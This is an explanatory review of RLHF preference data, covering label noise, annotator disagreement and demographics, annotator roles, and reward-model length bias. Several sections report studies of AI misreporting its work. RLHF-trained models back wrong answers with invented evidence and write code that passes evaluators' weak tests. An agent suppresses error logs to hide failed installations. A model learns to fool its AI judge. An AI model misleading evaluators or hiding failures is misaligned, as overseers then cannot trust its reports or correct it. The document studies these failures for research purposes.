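To test how much label errors matter, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons and trained reward models on them. The margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, halved with 16.3% of labels wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% wrong for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks as the annotators did, changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

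The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this difference. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share s of the labels is then reversed at random. The dataset will show a preference for A with probability

p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of ½ as p, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the pair correctly, but the gap between the two scores shrinks. If p is 90% and a fifth of the labels are reversed, p′ is 74%, and the difference in scores drops from 2.2 to 1.05. A developer could undo that particular change by doubling every score or halving β.

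Changes in the ranking do more lasting harm. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice these changes, since it fell by only 0.9 points. Nearly as many pairs must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. Wu's model judges were also easiest to mislead when their initial preference was weak. If people behave like this too, their errors will be concentrated in the pairs with narrow margins, where they do the most damage.

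Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. Even at 50%, the faulty reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising with the number of candidates. This rise is no evidence of better answers, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8, whatever the scores measure.

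Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and production reward models are usually larger than the ones in the study. Wu also estimates that perhaps 10% to 15% of the original labels are wrong, not counting the reversals.

### Disagreement that is not noise

When two annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have different preferences. A dataset with one label per pair of responses cannot distinguish these cases. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each.

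In a study of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, preferences counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer while another strongly preferred the other.

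The team then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for a pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
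| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what a database server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so an annotator could prefer either answer without being mistaken. The sorting also involved judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed with one another only moderately.

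Annotators can be reliable and still disagree, as when one always prefers short answers and another always prefers long ones. This is a problem for RLHF, which gives each answer a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings, then compared its scores for pairs of answers. The average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The reward model thus treated divided opinion slightly more like a clear preference than like a tie.

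Developers can also remove disagreement from a dataset before releasing it. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. Leaving out such pairs makes the remaining labels look more reliable, but it removes evidence that users want different things.

### Judgements that change with working conditions

Lasting differences between annotators partly follow their backgrounds. A single annotator may also judge differently at the start of a shift than after hours of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that such changes could affect what a model learns. They extend the Bradley-Terry formula by letting an answer's score depend on the annotator's state, s:

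P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

The reward model learns from the average of labels that annotators give in many different states. If those states vary independently around a normal condition, their effects on the labels mostly cancel. But if many annotators work under the same strain for months, the average shifts, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted average.

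Shared conditions also make annotators' errors similar, which reduces the amount of independent information in the data. Suppose that 1,000 labels contain errors with a correlation of 0.05 between any two labels. By the standard formula for correlated samples, 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), their average is about as precise as that of 20 independent labels. Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal the problem, since people under the same strain may well agree.

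The idea that psychological strain on annotators affects preference data is so far a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of annotators. They point out that most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, and much less concerns people who rank answers. Strain could affect preference data if the same workers do both jobs, or if the ranking work itself is distressing. Public datasets rarely record annotators' workloads, breaks or earlier tasks.

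The proposed audit looks for traces in the finished models, especially intense and immediate emotional validation of the user. This style would be weak evidence about annotators, because fine-tuning examples or a deliberate design choice could also produce it. Giving the same annotators the same response pairs under different workloads would be a more direct test.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

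When a question has a correct answer, the annotator's taste matters less, but the annotator has to recognise that answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues examined whether training on human approval makes correct answers harder to recognise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

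In the first task, reading comprehension, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model against a reward model built for this task, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

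In the second task, a different model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the code and write their own tests. People in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so to imitate this, the team rewarded the model during training for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | All misjudgements before | All misjudgements after |
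|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The trained reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The student evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so they had not become less careful through lack of effort.

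Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code and reported serious faults in their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training program cut each story short after about 480 tokens, which they estimate left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Under these conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can raise its reward by sounding correct.

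The three critics repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone may not explain the original pattern. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

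A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that truncation is common in practice, and that a reward model that cannot see the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The critics accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading behaviour, but they object to calling this training setup standard.

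The objection is convincing for the reading task. People did accept more wrong answers after training, but the model had learned under conditions that made it nearly impossible to succeed honestly. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because the program cut off only about a third of the problems, and the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. The reward was also based on observations of how people check code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

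### Errors outside the evaluator's view

An evaluator who reasons well can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem, known as partial observability, mathematically. The evaluator in the paper uses a log to compare what a model did, and has to guess at anything the log leaves out.

In one paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then choose to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The CUDA installation may fail, but the agent can add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages. If it does this and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

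Suppose the evaluator sees such a log and thinks there is a 20% chance it hides a failure. Suppose also that hiding an error makes the true outcome one point worse. Using Lang and colleagues' values, the evaluator will score the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome after the drivers are in place | True value | Value the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stops without trying | 1 | −0.2 |
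| Installation fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails and the agent hides it | −5 | −0.2 |

The evaluator gets −0.2 by averaging the scores for the two possible explanations of the log, weighted by their probabilities: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5). A hidden failure so scored gets 3.8 points more than a visible one, although it is actually worse. Success scores the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so RLHF trains the agent to always suppress them.

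If the evaluator believes with probability p that a clean log conceals a failure, and hiding a failure carries an extra penalty c, then hiding it scores better than honesty whenever p is below 5 / (5 + c). When c is 1, honesty scores better only if p is above 83%. Unlimited comparisons would not help, because each one repeats the same mistaken inference. The argument also applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

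Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the model makes its work look better than it is. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the model spends effort proving its success when the evaluator would rather it did not. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail because a sceptical evaluator would otherwise assume it had skipped a step. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best. Lang and colleagues prove that this policy must show at least one of the two faults compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would reject.

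The proof assumes that the evaluator's suspicions do not depend on the policy that RLHF produces. An evaluator who knew exactly how the model behaved would infer the right values on average, though Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. They also built the evaluator's beliefs into the training method. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine what the evaluator wanted. Using the method with real people would require knowing what each person believes about events they did not see.

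### Helping people judge

The usual response to these problems is to have other AI systems help the evaluator. One model can criticise another's answer, two models can argue opposite sides, or a model can break a hard judgement into parts that a person can check. This help is meant to reduce mistakes that evaluators make because they lack skill or knowledge, and it does little about differences in taste.

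In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested assistance with fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models, a task that annotators already find hard. Their assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

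People were more accurate than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the assistant had found raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much. As they gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to make their judgements worse.

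This study took its correct answers from careful human raters, so it covers only errors that people can find with enough effort. It also does not show how much splitting sentences into claims contributed. Jain and colleagues cite a similar limit in earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. CriticGPT beat individual people at the task, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with help from a mostly correct AI system, also found that useful help was difficult to provide.

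Debate gives the evaluator arguments on both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the topics. These included supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

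Among participants who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half the participants began with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one, so starting accuracy should have been near 50%, and part of the gain may reflect an unusually low start. Another group talked to a single model that argued for one assigned statement, a setup meant to resemble ordinary RLHF feedback. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant. The debate group thus finished about 9 points ahead, a smaller difference than its own 16-point gain, and was still wrong more than 40% of the time.

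Combining several people's judgements after a debate improved accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence also helped identify accurate individual judgements. Those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer could keep only such labels, but would have to discard most of the judgements. Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

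Better judgements help alignment only if they stay better during training, when a model adapts to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using an AI judge instead of people. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and reached 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

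The improvement depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Human annotators also tend to favour longer answers, so debates with human judges may need similar limits.

It is uncertain how well debate will work with much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and others that compared four oversight games at different gaps in ability between the overseer and the system it supervises. At a given gap, debate succeeded most often, but the success rate fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

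## Who the annotators are and what authority they have

When people disagree about taste or values, the result of training depends on who compares the model's outputs and how much authority their choices have. In the best-documented early systems, a few dozen people made most of the comparisons.

### The people behind the early assistants

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group, so it used those answers to look for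 a range of sensitivities.

The contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, hired to check the results, did not take the test and agreed about 77% of the time, so the screened group was the less consistent of the two.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's looser approach to collecting the HH-RLHF comparisons. The researchers invited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 workers soon produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model, judged how sophisticated and varied the conversations were, and kept a "select" group of workers for the rest of the project. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with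 anyone else, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Both teams surveyed their workers.

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic general workers | Anthropic select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Fewer than half of OpenAI's contractors answered the demographic survey, and each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points in the results. Just over half of the respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

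The two companies' pools had little in common except their education and the near absence of older people. OpenAI's pool also changed over time. The annotators in its earlier summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American than its later ones. At Google, people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the workers who rated conversations for *LaMDA* (2022), an early chatbot model, compared with its users.

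Anthropic also recruited 324 US workers to provoke its models into harmful answers. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 79% of them were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the national share. About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks. A survey that counts each worker once can therefore misrepresent whose judgements make up most of a dataset.

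### What developers disclose now

Most of what is publicly known about annotators still comes from these early papers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families, from InstructGPT to GPT-5, and found that details about annotators became scarce after the first releases. OpenAI's reports after InstructGPT add nothing about how it hires or selects annotators. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but gave neither the number of annotators nor their backgrounds. Google said that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but not whether these include preference data. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 contain a general statement about data-labelling platforms, similar to the one in its 2026 system card.

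Bommasani et al. (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored developers on what they publish and similarly found persistent secrecy about data labour across most or all of them. A year later the average score had fallen to 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). That average also covers subjects such as environmental impact, so it is only indirect evidence about annotators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that the pattern arises because large developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

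### Three roles for an annotator

Whether relying on 40 contractors is a problem depends on their role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, or supply evidence about something the designers do not know. They may also have authority, which means the designers must follow their decisions because of whom the annotators represent.

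Annotators might be asked whether an assistant's joke about a religious minority is harmful. If their role is to provide evidence, they could help establish either what harm the joke would do or what the community thinks of it. The choice of role determines most of the task's design.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | What to do if 60% say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
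| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this break company policy? | Compare with the designers' labels | Record "harmful" and treat the rest as error |
| Evidence about harm | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, would this do harm? | See whether annotators agree | Usually record "harmful" |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would the community find this harmful? | Do not expect agreement | Record 60% |
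| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Do not expect agreement | Apply a fair decision rule, such as majority vote |

The reason for using majority vote depends on the annotators' role. When annotators give evidence about a fact, the argument is statistical. If 101 people make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. When annotators hold authority, the majority's decision stands because the procedure is fair, regardless of whether anyone is right, and a critic would have to argue that the procedure treats some group unfairly. Combining divided votes into one reward is a further mathematical problem.

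The annotators' role also determines whether an unrepresentative pool is a problem. If they are meant to extend the designers' judgement, they should think like the designers, and the real objection is to the designers having the decision at all. If they are meant to give evidence about community opinion, an unrepresentative pool makes that evidence unreliable.

When gathering evidence about actual harm, including a wide range of people matters more than matching their proportions in the population. A proportional sample of 40 people would include two members of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Those two might be the only ones to recognise an insult in a joke, and the other 38 could outvote them. A designer who wants to know about harm should recruit more people from the minority than its share of the population and listen to their reasons.

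Annotators in the authority role have a claim to decide mostly because they are representative. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and says the company must agree to accept its decisions, much as a government can set up an agency that it does not control. By that standard, neither InstructGPT's contractors nor Anthropic's select workers had authority, because they were not a random or representative sample and the companies could overrule them.

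Actual projects mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and their screening for agreement fits the extension role. But they also tested how well applicants could recognise speech that would offend other groups, which suggests they wanted evidence. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under evidence because the workers could interpret the terms themselves. He objects that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases reduced the workers' independence. Bai and colleagues describe the channel mainly as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems, but they also used Slack to send select workers further instructions, including one to treat confident factual errors as harmful.

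Vague instructions make annotators more likely to judge answers on different grounds. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". They could read that as asking them to apply OpenAI's policy, give their own opinions or guess what most people think, and different annotators may have read it differently. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. Nobody appears to have tested the idea, but it would be easy to do by giving similar groups of annotators the same answers with differently worded questions.

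Coyne proposes separating the questions and choosing a role for each. Designers could decide the assistant's tone, people with medical knowledge could check a dosage, and a representative group could decide whether the assistant should take a stand on a political dispute. This would cost more than a single comparison of overall quality and, as Coyne acknowledges, would leave open who decides when the answers conflict. But it would make responsibility clearer. When a company describes its annotators as representatives but selects them for agreement with its staff, the annotators appear to make a decision that the company still controls.

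### Whose opinions the models match

The best-known evidence of a skew comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Its test, OpinionQA, treats the probabilities a model gives to the options as its distribution of opinion, and compares this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

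For a question with N options in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a group choose the first of four options and half the second. A model that always picks the first gets W = 0.5 and a score of 0.83. One that always picks the fourth gets W = 2.5 and a score of 0.17. The final score is the average over all questions.

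| US group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In these figures, text-davinci-003 matches every group less well than the base model does, although people often cite the study as showing that RLHF moved models towards liberal and wealthy Americans. The match fell least for liberals and high earners. One reason for the overall decline is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people within each group disagree. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared it with each group's most common answer on contentious topics, it came close to the typical liberal or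 moderate view, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

On religion, however, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models and still best matched moderates and people on low incomes, so training on human feedback does not always shift a model's opinions as it did with OpenAI's models. Telling a model which group to imitate improved most scores modestly but left the differences between groups in place.

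These models are now several generations old, and a multiple-choice survey may not predict what a chatbot says in conversation. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, studied a task closer to current training, in which models judge text in place of annotators. They had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. They then compared the ratings with 43,402 judgements by 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew, using the same kind of score as OpinionQA.

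When the models were not told whose view to take, they matched White annotators better than Black annotators, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education. They matched men and women about equally well. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for versions tuned to follow instructions. Differences in the number of annotators per text explain part of these gaps, particularly for base models, but the order of the groups mostly stayed the same after the researchers corrected for those differences.

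Age followed a different pattern, with base models generally closest to the oldest annotators, who were in their sixties, and most tuned models closest to the youngest. A developer who replaces a narrow group of people with an AI judge therefore still does not get neutral judgments.

### Attempts to widen the pool

Recruiting a broader group of annotators is hard. Bai and colleagues found that data from international workers on Mechanical Turk was of considerably lower quality, though they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and its contractors sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple requests in languages they did not speak. Coyne attributes the shortage of representative datasets to the cost of annotation and the reliance on crowd workers. One exception is PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and others,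 which collects feedback from a deliberately varied group and links it to the individuals who gave it.

A cheaper idea is to ask a model to answer as a member of a missing group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the prompt that gave the annotator's gender, age, race or education. The line made 10 of 11 base models more accurate. For tuned models the average effect was close to zero, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. When a tuned model judged offensiveness as a Black annotator, its ratings were 0.074 points further from those of actual Black annotators than when it had no profile.

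The models exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 points more offensive than the average annotator did, and telling the tuned models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Asian annotators rated emails as slightly less polite than average, but the models rated emails as more polite when told to answer as an Asian person. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. A simulated panel could look diverse while reproducing a model's stereotypes, so it cannot replace recruiting the people concerned.

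Another approach gives a representative public group the job of writing principles, which a model then applies to individual answers.

### From a narrow pool to narrow values

The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models may have come from a small, young, educated group of annotators, but the evidence is indirect. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to the models' resembled InstructGPT's contractors. They warned against inferring the make-up of the workforce from this. OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models or details about the annotators.

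The resemblance is also looser than it appears. OpenAI's survey asked about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, so its results don't show whether the contractors were liberal, wealthy or religious. Only 17% of respondents were American, while OpinionQA compares models with groups of Americans, who may share few political opinions with people of the same age and education in other countries.

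Some of the skew existed before annotation. All nine models in OpinionQA, including the base models, poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. The gap between White and Black annotators in the newer study was also present in base models, where it was larger. These differences probably come from pretraining text. Pretraining text alone cannot explain why tuned models move towards younger annotators, or why OpenAI's moved towards liberal answers, so post-training must also contribute to the skew.

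An employer's guidelines can change what the same annotators choose. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. Selecting applicants who agree with the researchers can also bring a varied group closer to one view.

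The choice of prompts matters too. Most of InstructGPT's came from customers using OpenAI's test interface. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. Only about 8% of the labelled prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinions, and about 1% asked for a moral judgement, so few comparisons could have taught the model a political position directly. A shift in its politics would have to come mostly from the example answers, from the few comparisons on such subjects, or from a general style associated with certain views. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, ordinary instruction data was enough to move a model's stance on immigration, which makes the example answers a plausible source.

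Annotators' backgrounds also predict their individual choices poorly. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and others (2025), who assembled the ratings used in the newer study, and by Sorensen and others (2025), in which demographic labels predicted a person's judgements less well than that person's earlier judgements or stated values did. One Reddit comment in the data shows how a label such as gender can be a poor predictor. Four men all gave the comment middling ratings for offensiveness. Of four women, two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. Both groups had the same average, but the women's ratings varied far more.

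The composition of a pool can matter even when demographics only weakly predict individual ratings. Averaging can cancel out personal quirks, as it does random slips, but it doesn't remove a small difference shared by a group. The largest racial difference in average offensiveness in the data, 0.052, is about a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. Replacing the whole pool with Black annotators would move the average rating by about that much, though it could matter more for particular texts. The pool's composition could have a much larger effect on ratings about abortion or gun control, where groups differ more.

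Ouyang and colleagues ran one small test of how much a reward model depends on particular annotators. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The difference is small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions, so the test gives little evidence of how a differently recruited group would judge.

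To separate the causes, a developer could start with one base model and one set of prompts and answers. Two groups of annotators with different survey opinions would each label every pair twice, some weeks apart, using a different set of guidelines each time. The developer would then train a model on each of the four resulting datasets. If the choice of annotators is responsible, the models should differ between groups under the same guidelines, and each should shift towards its own annotators' opinions. If the guidelines are responsible, the two groups' models should be similar under the same guidelines and change in the same way when the guidelines change. A skew found in the base model and all four trained models would suggest that pretraining is the cause. Repeating the experiment with other prompts would test their influence, and repeating each training run would show how much of the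 difference is due to chance.

This requires knowing who labelled what and having several people judge each pair. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money.

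## What reward models learn and how optimising them fails

In classic RLHF, annotators' choices shape the assistant only through what the reward model learns from them. The reward model, a language model with a scoring layer, is trained on comparisons of only a few answers to each prompt. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers, so the reward model has to score text no annotator saw. As training continues, these answers become less like the ones annotators compared.

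Many different scoring functions can fit the same comparisons about equally well and still score new answers differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. On held-out helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

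### Length, layout and a confident tone

A reward model can reduce its training loss by using any feature more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and length is an easy one to pick up. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the gain came from a shift to longer answers. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

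| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Annotators | Votes on a technical forum | Generated automatically |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

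To compute the win rates, language models compared each trained model's outputs with those of the model before PPO. On WebGPT, a dataset of answers to open-ended questions, nearly all the increase in reward came from longer answers. On all three datasets, a reward for length alone worked about as well as the learned reward.

Longer answers can be better because they contain more information, and the judges may also have favoured length. But this bias cannot explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers produced longer text than the length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description.

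Length also accounted for much of what the WebGPT reward model had learned. When the team balanced the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

Layout and tone have similar effects. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), people and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also favours emojis and links, but people do not.

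Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overshot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each test paired a wrong answer with either a correct answer of about the same length or a padded version almost three times as long. An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to eliminate the preference for long answers, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

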